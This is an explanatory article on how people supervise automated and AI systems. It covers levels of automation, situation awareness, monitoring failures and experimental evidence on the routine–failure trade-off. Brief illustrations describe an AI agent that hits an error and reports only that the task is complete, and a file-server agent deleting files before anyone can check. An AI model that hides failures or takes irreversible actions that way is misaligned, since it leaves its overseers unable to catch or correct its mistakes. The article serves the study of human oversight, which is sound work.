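# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision of AI systems: approving, monitoring and situation awareness

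## What it means to be in the loop, on the loop or out of it

Human supervision of an automated system means that a person keeps some power over what the system does while it runs. Engineers, military planners and AI developers describe its forms in terms of a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, decides what to do and does it. A person in the loop is part of that cycle, which halts without them. A person on the loop watches from outside and can interrupt it. When people are out of the loop, the cycle runs with nobody watching. The choice between these arrangements matters most when the system makes a mistake, because it affects what the supervisor knows and how much time they have left to act.

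An example shows the differences. A company is tidying its file server with an AI agent, an AI model that carries out multi-step work by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The agent has found 4,000 files that look unused and is about to delete them. The administrator responsible for the server has gone to lunch.

With a human in the loop, the agent shows the administrator the deletion command and does nothing until she comes back and approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent announces the deletion and carries it out unless she stops it, so the files are gone before she has finished eating. With the human out of the loop, the agent deletes the files, and nobody is assigned to watch or has a way to stop it. In an on-call design, the agent also works alone, but it calls for a person when it cannot resolve something, such as a folder with no identifiable owner. The administrator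 then has to make sense of a job she has not been following.

Now suppose that thirty of the files are the only copies of signed contracts. An administrator who must approve the deletion could catch this, and so could one who is watching it and ready to stop it. But both would have to read the list, and few people read 4,000 file names carefully. An administrator can have authority over the deletion without paying attention to it, yet people who discuss human oversight often assume that anyone with authority is also paying attention.

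Designers can build all of these arrangements into the same product. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises and logs a user's medication, all with the same interface and recognition process. One required confirmation, another made the entry automatically and then offered an undo button, and the last was fully automatic. The undo button lets the user veto an action after it has happened, which works well for a log entry but works for a deleted file only if somebody kept a backup.

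### Ten levels, and the debate about weapons

The best-known scale between manual work and full automation comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control submersibles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and distinguished ten levels of automation. Most later authors copy the wording of *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. In paraphrase, the levels are these:

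| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
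| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

If an administrator does not answer, that counts as refusal at level 5 but as consent at level 6. At levels 7 to 9 she finds out only after the system has acted, if at all, so she is on the loop only to the extent that she can still undo the action.

A single scale from 1 to 10 also suggests that more automation must mean less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" for this reason, and puts the level of automation and the level of human control on two separate axes, aiming for a high score on both. An agent would score high on both if, for example, it cleared out the whole server unaided but moved the files to a bin from which the administrator could restore any of them for a month.

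The phrase "on the loop" spread through military planning and the debate over autonomous weapons. The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Its planners expected that by 2047 machines could complete the military decision cycle (observe, orient, decide, act) in micro- or nanoseconds. They also wanted the people monitoring to remain able to override the system instantaneously. It is hard to see how both could hold for any single decision, since a person needs a good fraction of a second to react.

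Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined the three terms. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input. The report's own examples show that these labels can be a poor guide to how much control a person has. An operator of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, has about half a second to override it, according to an expert quoted in the report, and few operators are willing to challenge the machine. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response and waits for a command to fire, which puts its operator in the loop, but the operator must decide almost at once or the interception fails. The two operators have different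 formal authority, but neither has time to form an independent judgment. The South Korean SGR-1 sentry robot could not fire without a human command when the report appeared, but an engineering journal had reported that it also had an automatic mode, so a weapon's category may depend on which mode it is set to.

Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the human's supervision was very limited. The Pentagon used different categories. In a later briefing, Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its "on the loop" to the US category "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and noted that the broader US term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

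Writers on AI inherited these terms and also use them loosely. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, stays close to the military usage. With a human in the loop, the application cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. With a human on the loop, it can work almost alone under normal conditions. Others use "human in the loop" for nearly any human participation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase to three traditions. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm; in the weapons debate, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human gives feedback that trains the model. Someone using an AI agent today may have all three roles at once, in addition to their own work.

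### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer sharper, causal definitions based on what would happen if the person did nothing. They complain that computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both an annotator who repeatedly labels examples at a learning system's request and a manager who could in theory override a hiring algorithm. In their definitions, a person is in the loop if no run of the decision process can produce an output without their contribution, a role they compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process always produces an output without them when nobody outside it intervenes, but in some possible run they intervene and prevent, change or override the output. Baum and Laux compare this role to a switch.

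On this account, the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, though the ten-level scale treats it as one more increment. The definitions also cover the person who watches without intervening. She is in the loop if the output needs her sign-off, however routine the sign-off has become. If it doesn't, her watching has no effect on this particular output, though it means she would have stopped a bad one.

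The same person can be in the loop for one process and on the loop for another. Baum and Laux describe an autonomous vehicle that changes lanes only when the human confirms, picks its own route unless the human overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The human is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, but can at most adjust the settings for emergency braking beforehand. Baum and Laux count setting such limits in advance as a form of being on the loop too, which they call anticipatory. They also distinguish a synchronous form (watching live) and an asynchronous form (reading the logs later and correcting how the system behaves from then on). *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes university tutors who review an AI learning assistant's past conversations with students. These tutors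 are on the loop asynchronously, so they can improve later answers but cannot stop one already given. Here, "human on the loop" means the synchronous form unless qualified, because only a person watching live can halt an action in progress.

Baum and Laux argue that human oversight is always an on-the-loop role. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging it is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a perfunctory human signature might seem enough to avoid that restriction. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. On Baum and Laux's reading, a well-prepared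 monitor under Article 14 may therefore protect people better than a nominal approver under Article 22.

The claim is partly a choice of definition. An administrator who opens some of the files before approving their deletion is surely overseeing the agent in the ordinary sense, and Baum and Laux would say that she holds two roles at once. But they keep the roles apart because, they argue, someone who has to act for the process to work becomes part of it and may lose the distance needed to judge it.

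### Which part of the work the machine does

An agent does most of its work before the final action is released. Parasuraman and his co-authors divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation depends on which stages a machine takes over and how much of each it does.

On the file server, acquiring information means listing the files with their sizes and dates of last use. Analysis means inferring from this list that 4,000 of them are unused. Selection means deciding to delete them rather than, say, archive them, and the last stage is running the command. An administrator could do the first three stages herself and leave the command to a script, or the agent could do those three and leave the command to her. Both designs have a human in the loop. She knows why each file is on the list if she put it there,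 but if the agent did, she has to reconstruct the reasons for its conclusion or take them on trust.

According to the abstract of the 2000 paper, automation changes human activity and "does not merely supplant" it. An approver who used to search and compare now evaluates a finished proposal, and her information about the files comes from the system whose proposal she is supposed to check. A mistake in the analysis, such as treating "not opened for two years" as "not needed", does not show up in the command she approves, which will run correctly but delete the wrong files.

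### Situation awareness and how to measure it

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term "situation awareness" for the knowledge a supervisor needs. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future. The administrator has level 1 if she sees that the agent is working in a folder called "2019_final". She has level 2 if she realises that the folder holds contracts with no other copy. She has level 3 if she anticipates that tonight's backup will overwrite yesterday's, after which she cannot get the contracts back.

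Endsley's main example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their map marked with the letter R, and entered R into the flight management computer. In the computer's database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice that they were off course, then spent several minutes trying to work out what the automation was doing, which Endsley classes as a loss of level 2 situation awareness. They turned back towards the right course while still descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicated that they knew how close the terrain was. The crew were fully in the loop for the first turn, which the aircraft made only because a pilot had commanded it, but they did not know what they had commanded.

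Endsley reviewed accidents at major airlines between 1989 and 1992 and found that situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88% of those associated with human error. The figure deserves some caution because a concept that includes seeing, understanding and anticipating will fit most human errors in some way. Saying that a crew lacked situation awareness can mean little more than that they did not know what was about to go wrong. The concept is more useful when someone measures it before the outcome is known.

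Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure situation awareness. While a participant works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the displays and asks questions such as what her altitude is, which aircraft is closest and which aircraft will soon be in conflict. The experimenter then compares her answers with the state of the frozen simulation and scores each level of situation awareness separately. A participant who is confident but wrong gets a low score, whereas a questionnaire about how aware she felt would miss her error. The method requires a task that can be paused. It also tests memory, so a person who does not remember a value but knows where to look it up may do worse on the test than in practice.

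The technique would adapt easily to the file server. An experimenter could freeze the screen just before the approval and ask the supervisor which folder the agent is working in, why it classified these files as unused and what it will do next.

### How monitoring fails

The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, was already worried about supervisory jobs in 1983, when its *Research Needs for Human Factors* described a growing class of operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in such jobs face the out-of-the-loop problem, which means that after only monitoring, they are less able to notice a failure and take over. Endsley divides the problem into a loss of skill and a loss of situation awareness, and attributes the loss of awareness to several mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

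The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare events as time on watch increases. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiments in the 1940s, participants watched a pointer step around a blank dial and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more of these as the session went on. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. This figure is rough and comes from monotonous displays. Text in an AI agent's log often arrives faster than anyone can read it, so overload may impair monitoring before boredom does.

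Complacency means checking a system too little because it has been reliable. An administrator who has watched the agent delete the right files two hundred times will look less closely at the next batch. Up to a point this is reasonable, since checking takes time and seldom finds anything. How much checking is too little depends on how often the agent errs and how much harm an error does, but she usually doesn't know either.

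Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, and it can persist even when there is evidence that the machine is wrong in the case at hand. It is as much a risk for the person who approves as for the person who watches. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect, anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. They also describe approval fatigue, in which users who face one permission prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

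Automation can also hide signs of trouble that a person would otherwise notice. If a tank leaks, an automatic controller opens the inlet valve further to compensate, so the level on the display stays steady and drops only once the valve is fully open. Bainbridge called this camouflage, and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A software agent can also hide a problem if it hits an error, tries another route and reports only that the task is complete.

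The last of Endsley's mechanisms is passive processing. People who have to generate an action themselves must work out the situation first, but they may not take in the same information if they receive it ready-made. Endsley and Kiris looked for this effect in a 1995 route-planning experiment. Bainbridge had already pointed to memory research in which people remembered material better the more they had processed its meaning. She also noted that a standard way to keep plant operators attentive is to make them log instrument readings, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

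### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants and flight decks, and her short paper is still the usual starting point for this subject. She criticizes designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. They also expect operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

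Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have lost this skill. If the readings then oscillate, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or the operator's poor control. Something has probably already gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the operator lacks the extra skill and lighter workload that the situation requires.

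Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge that people acquire by acting and seeing the results, and that they retrieve efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

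The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over within seconds has to act on minimal information.

Monitoring an automated system is hard, as is taking over from it. People cannot stay vigilant for unlikely events, so an automatic alarm has to detect them, and then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. A more basic problem is that the designer installed the computer because it makes decisions faster, and on more variables, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designer brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it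 is unclear why human judgement should prevail. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

She described the problem as a paradox, in that automation gives the operator a job that only someone in active control could do. Better automation makes this worse, because an operator who seldom intervenes gets little practice on the job. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

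Her remedies depend on how fast failures develop and how much a shutdown costs. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where failures develop within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if it can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. In cases between these two, operators can gain time with responses they have practised many times on a simulator. She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

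Bainbridge argues from a handful of studies and does not estimate how large any of these effects are. She shows that "the person will take over" is an assumption about a particular person's skill, knowledge and attention, which a designer has to make true. She does not show that people should do more by hand, and some of the studies she cites favour automation. Ephrath and Young found that manual control gave better performance on a single control task, but that an autopilot gave better performance in a complex cockpit simulator.

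The argument applies unevenly to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues extend it to agents, and cite evidence that developers who supervise coding agents become distant from the code they must review. But an agent is often easier to stop than an aircraft. On the file server, taking over may only involve pressing a key and restoring a backup, which takes little manual skill. The administrator still has to notice that something is wrong, which is no easier with an agent than at the chemical plant.

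### Authority and engagement

Whether a person is in the loop or on it does not determine how active she is. Baum and Laux do expect some connection, because in their view monitoring demands sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. Approval at least brings the person back to the screen at each decision, but it cannot make her think about what she sees there.

Baum and Laux also separate engagement from independence of judgement. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality overlay is fully engaged, but she sees the tissue boundaries that the system draws and could not form the same judgement without it. By contrast, a judge who weighs a computed risk score against her own reading of the case has reasoning that the system did not supply. Even an active supervisor can repeat the system's errors if all her information comes from it.

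A designer can read off from the software whether a person must approve or can only veto. To find out whether that person is active or passive, somebody has to observe her at work or ask her questions of the SAGAT kind. For the administrator and her file server, the combinations look like this:

| | Active engagement | Passive engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **Must approve (in the loop)** | She opens a sample of the files, finds a signed contract and refuses the deletion. | She has approved forty deletions this morning and approves the next by reflex. |
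| **Can veto (on the loop)** | She follows the agent's progress, sees that it will reach the contracts folder next and stops it in time. | The progress window is open behind her email, and the deletion runs to the end. |

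## Laboratory experiments on what each level of automation costs

To measure what a supervisor loses by leaving work to a machine, experimenters let the machine do part of a task for a while, make it fail, and see how well the person copes. Much of this research concerns the routine–failure trade-off, the hypothesis that the more of a task a machine performs, the better the person and machine do together while the machine works, and the worse the person does when it fails. Researchers also call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

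The usual explanation for the hypothesis is that people who have less to do on the automated task turn their attention to other work, so they know less about the task when they suddenly have to take it over again. If this is right, workload and situation awareness should fall together as the degree of automation rises.

Because failures are rare, a designer needs to know how much worse they get as automation increases. Suppose a more automated version of the file-server agent saves the administrator ten minutes on every job but adds five hours to the clean-up whenever it fails. She saves time overall as long as fewer than one job in thirty fails. If clean-up time instead stayed level up to some high degree of automation and rose only after that, the designer could automate up to that point without this trade-off.

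### A navigation aid that fails

In an early test, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and varied how much control the operator kept. When the expert system failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those with low situation awareness took longer. The loss of awareness depended heavily on the level of control.

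Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, rather than complacency, lapses of vigilance or a change in feedback. The link with the level of control fits this explanation, since an operator with more control has more to work out. But it also partly fits complacency, because someone who has handed over more of a job may check less of it.

Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), describe a "passive information processor" as someone who observes the actions of a computer or another operator and accepts or rejects them. They class this role as out of the loop, even though the person may have the power to refuse every action. This matters particularly for approval designs, because someone whose approval the system requires can be formally in the loop but still out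 of it in Kaber and Endsley's sense.

### Ten ways of sharing one task

A second experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), used a new ten-level scale. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's, this scale divides the work into four roles: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each role is assigned to the person, the computer or both, depending on the level. For example, the person monitors the displays at level 1, the computer does so at level 10, and both do at the levels in between.

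| Level | Generates options | Selects an option | Implements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
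| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper gives more detail on what is evidently the same experiment. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, and a half-finished elimination earned nothing, so participants had to plan which ones to eliminate.

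Each student worked through four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters measured situation awareness with SAGAT, freezing each trial three times.

While the automation worked, people processed the most boxes when the computer helped only with implementation, at levels 2 and 3. They processed fewer when they and the computer generated options together, and Endsley and Kaber report that this joint planning led to worse performance than planning by either one alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the planning role may have overloaded the operators. That explanation is odd because people who did all the planning themselves at levels 2 and 3 did better. Perhaps comparing the computer's options with one's own takes longer than the task allows.

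The ranking changes when levels are compared by how many boxes reached the centre. By that measure manual control was worst, and levels 7 and 8 were best. Level 8 involved joint planning, so its participants processed fewer boxes than those at levels 2 and 3, but they let fewer reach the centre. Level 8 might be the better design for an operator whose main job is to avoid missing anything, at least while the computer works.

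When the automation failed, people recovered better if they had been taking part in implementation. At levels 3 and 8, where they had been working with a queue of boxes for the computer to process, people recovered more slowly and then processed fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to people thinking about future boxes and paying too little attention to the present. In her later summary of these results, Endsley calls the people with advance queues the most out of the loop.

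Level 3 suggests that requiring a human decision may not be enough to keep people ready. A participant at this level made all the plans and chose every box, and the computer could not act without her choice. She was formally in the loop but was still slow to recover. On the file server, the equivalent would be an administrator who picks the files herself, queues the deletions and starts thinking about tomorrow's job.

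More surprisingly, given the navigation experiment, people understood the situation better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer selected the option or shared the selection with them. The levels differed reliably only on the questions about comprehension, such as which boxes had priority and how far their processing had got. Endsley and Kaber also found lower workload when the computer made the choice. Having to monitor, plan and choose at speed probably left people little time to take in the screen. In her summary, Endsley describes the best conditions as those in which people are involved and aware but "not overloaded", and giving them more to do can overload them.

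Level 8 therefore combined good comprehension with slow recovery. These results are compatible because the experimenters measured them in separate trials. The questions tested what people understood while the automation was working properly, and someone may know the state of the task well then and still be looking at the queue when the computer fails.

The experiment also compared ten levels with only thirty people, so it could easily have missed real differences. A participant whose computer fails three times in ten minutes soon learns to expect failures, and would probably be readier for one than someone who has worked with a reliable system for months.

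### Combining eighteen experiments

By the early 2010s, the results of individual studies conflicted enough that no single study could settle the question. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis published in *Human Factors* in 2014. Each study compared at least two degrees of automation, in tasks ranging from process control to aviation.

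Onnasch and her colleagues first had to put such different systems in order. They counted a system as more automated if the machine did more within a stage of the task, took over a later stage, or both. They gave manual control a rank of 0 and numbered the other conditions upwards. They then ranked the same conditions by outcome, for instance from the worst routine performance to the best. Two conditions shared a rank if the study had found no statistically significant difference between them.

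For each study they calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one ranks higher on the outcome, minus the number in which it ranks lower, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of +1 means that the outcome always rises with automation, and −1 means that it always falls. A value near 0 means that it does not consistently rise or fall.

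When ranks are tied, the corrected divisor is the square root of (all pairs × untied pairs). Suppose a study compares three degrees of automation, and the two higher ones both gave better results than the lowest but did not differ from each other. Two of the three pairs agree and one is tied, so tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.816. This exact value appears several times in the meta-analysis, and it does not measure how much better the two higher conditions were.

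Onnasch and her colleagues then averaged the taus across studies. The table gives their averages, along with how the individual studies divided.

| Outcome | Studies | Rose with automation | No clear relation | Fell with automation | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.509 | .0005 |
| Manual performance after failure | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.337 | .031 |
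| Subjective workload | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.294 | .049 |

As the trade-off predicts, routine performance improved with automation, while situation awareness and manual performance after a failure got worse. The meta-analysis describes the lumberjack hypothesis as "fairly conclusively" confirmed, but that is too strong for every effect except the improvement in routine performance.

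The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if automation had no effect. A one-tailed test counts only results in the predicted direction, which is defensible when the prediction was made before seeing the data, but it halves the p-value. On a two-tailed test, the p-values would be about .06 for performance after failure and about .10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of .05. The workload result is weaker than reported, because its t statistic of −1.284 from 12 studies corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11 rather than the reported .056.

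Results also vary widely between the experiments behind the averages. In the analysis, Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment has a tau of −0.837 for both awareness and performance after failure, close to the worst possible. Endsley and Kaber's has +0.597 for awareness and +0.025 for performance after failure. Tau measures only a general rise or fall, so the +0.025 does not rule out an effect of the design on recovery. Recovery was poor at levels 3 and 8, which are far apart on the scale.

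Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found no effect of the degree of automation on any of the outcomes. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) studied the routing of unmanned aircraft and found that routine performance fell as automation rose. Theirs was the only one of the 16 studies with this result.

The meta-analysis lists Endsley and Kaber's workload figure as +0.804, meaning that people felt a higher workload with more automation, but the original paper's abstract reports lower workload when the computer selected the options. If the sign is a mistake, correcting it would move the average for workload from −0.24 to about −0.38, which would fit the hypothesis better.

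Onnasch and her colleagues looked for features that might explain why the studies disagreed. They found no visible effect from the number of simultaneous tasks, the design of the displays or the expertise of the participants, most of whom were students. With so few studies, though, the analysis could have missed a considerable effect. None of the experiments had trained people by exposing them to automation failures beforehand, so the researchers could not test whether such training would reduce the trade-off.

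### From analysing information to recommending an action

The trade-off seemed to depend on whether a study compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects actions, the second and third of the four stages. In the six studies that did, the trade-off was much steeper, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure.

The meta-analysis illustrates the boundary with a medical example. One system might combine a patient's symptoms into a diagnosis and leave the physician to choose the treatment, while another might recommend the treatment as well. Onnasch and her colleagues argue that choosing an action oneself maintains the knowledge needed if the system breaks down. They connect this with the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they have produced it themselves.

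Both medical systems could have a human in the loop, since either could wait for the physician before anything happens to the patient. The boundary therefore separates some designs that require human approval from others. A physician who approves a recommended treatment has as much formal authority as one who chooses the treatment, but according to this account she is less prepared to carry on without the machine. The same would apply to an administrator who approves an agent's command to delete unused files instead of deciding what to do with a list of them.

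The evidence for the boundary is thin, however. Onnasch and her colleagues looked for it only after seeing the main results, and only two of the six studies supplied figures for manual performance after a failure. Those two studies had taus of −1.00 and −0.816, which average about −0.9, the steepest figure in the meta-analysis. Both came from overlapping teams that included Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, and Onnasch and Manzey also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

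Endsley and Kaber's experiment, which was not among the six, suggests a different boundary. They found that letting the computer select the option improved comprehension and made little difference to performance, but taking people out of implementation hurt recovery. On both accounts, people should keep some part in carrying out the task if they may have to take it over, as the meta-analysis recommends. The accounts differ on whether people also need to make the choices.

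### What the ranks leave out

A rank order shows the direction of an effect but not its size. Suppose people take 5, 6 and 7 seconds to recover at three increasing degrees of automation in one experiment, and 5, 6 and 60 seconds in another. If all the differences are significant, the performance ranks are identical and tau is −1 in both cases. A designer would accept the highest degree in the first experiment but might refuse it in the second. For the same reason, an average tau of −0.337 does not mean that people perform 34% worse.

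Ranks also cannot show how far automation can safely go. Onnasch and her colleagues conclude that no degree of automation is low enough to bring benefits without drawbacks, and they doubt the advice that medium levels are best. Their data do count against any one medium level being best everywhere. But a tau can be negative because each increase in automation does a little harm or because one increase does a lot, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the trade-off is linear.

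They used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so a conventional meta-analysis would have dropped many of the studies. Ranking lost some of the detail within each study. A difference that just missed significance became a tie, which probably made some real effects look smaller. The averaging also gave each study the same weight, whether it had compared two conditions or ten.

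Some designs could not be ranked. For example, one agent might analyse all the files by itself but propose no action, while another leaves the analysis to the administrator and then suggests a few things she might do. The ranking rules don't determine which is more automated, because the first does more within an earlier stage while the second reaches a later one. None of the 18 experiments compared designs like these, though designers of agents have to.

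Besides SAGAT scores and questionnaires, the meta-analysis counted certain errors as signs of low awareness, such as following wrong advice from the machine. A participant who does that has presumably misunderstood the situation, but an error used to measure low awareness cannot also be evidence that low awareness causes errors.

Finally, "manual performance after failure" only measures how well a person does the task by hand after the automation breaks down completely. This is the right test for an autopilot that disconnects. But the file-server agent that mistakes signed contracts for rubbish keeps running, so the administrator first has to notice the need to take over.

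## Nuclear operators with automated procedures

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students doing tasks they could learn in a few hours. A nuclear control-room crew has years of training, follows written procedures and works as a team, so one member may notice what another has missed. If professionals do not show the routine–failure trade-off, designers of complex systems need to worry about it less.

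In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the trade-off with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant instead of a single task. The experiment dates from 2002, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. It took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and its original investigators had not designed it to test this trade-off.

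### A relief valve that sticks open

Nuclear operators do much of their work by following step-by-step procedures, in which they check readings, confirm conditions and operate components. In the experiment, a computerised procedure system took over part of this work. Eight crews of three worked through four versions of a scenario, one by hand and the other three with increasing degrees of computer support.

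The scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. The crew spent about half an hour opening and closing 16 pilot valves, then checked whether all the relief valves had closed. One had stuck open because its pilot valve had failed, so the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met and the automation could not continue. The best response was to close a separate block valve, which does the stuck valve's job.

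A disturbance then followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump, that required the plant's pressure relief system again. If nobody closed the block valve quickly, the temperature would fall fast and the plant would lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which required the relief system, with its stuck valve, once more. Each version had a different stuck valve and a different disturbance, and the experimenters randomly assigned the versions to the degrees of automation.

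The experimenters measured response time, task performance and workload, and asked the operators how well they had cooperated with the automation and how much difficulty they had with the procedures. They measured situation awareness with a questionnaire at the end of each scenario. Operators rated the importance of eight process parameters, such as a pressure or a temperature, and the experimenters counted how often these ratings agreed with those of plant experts.

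| Measure | Change as automation increased | Test | Partial eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | No reliable change | | |
| Task performance | No reliable change | | |
| Workload | No reliable change | | |
| Situation awareness | Rose | F(3, 63) = 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the automation | Fell | F(3, 63) = 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Operators' rating of their own out-of-the-loop difficulty | Difficulty rose | F(3, 63) = 5.12 | 0.20 |

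Only the operators' own ratings went the way the trade-off would suggest, and awareness went the opposite way.

Partial eta-squared is the share of the variation that a factor explains, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. For an overall test of whether the conditions differ, it equals F × a ÷ (F × a + b), where a and b are the two numbers in brackets after F. This formula gives the reported values for the two ratings, but for awareness it gives only 0.11 instead of the reported 0.30. The 0.30 comes from a narrower test for a steady rise from each degree of automation to the next, according to a footnote in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 preview, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The steady rise is fairly clear (p = .01), but the overall difference is borderline (p = .05).

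### The objection to student data

In the same preview, Jamieson and Skraaning objected to the 2014 meta-analysis, whose averages support the trade-off. Only four of its 18 studies used participants other than students. One was the study of unmanned aircraft in which routine performance fell, and its participants were military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. In another, airline pilots did better at routine work with more automation. The other two found no reliable difference in routine performance. None of the four found a reliable effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure, where they measured these.

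This shows how little anyone knew about professionals, but it is weak evidence that the trade-off doesn't apply to them. Small studies seldom find significant differences, and one of the four studies had six participants and another had three per condition.

Jamieson and Skraaning also drew on other simulator studies. In a French experiment from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no reliable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The reported statistics imply only six participants, who were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators and worked alone. In a Norwegian study from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Experts who searched the records found 17 probable cases of crews falling out of the loop, but after a closer look the researchers concluded that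 performance had not declined as expected. Every crew had highly automated controls, so the study could not show whether they would have performed better with less automation.

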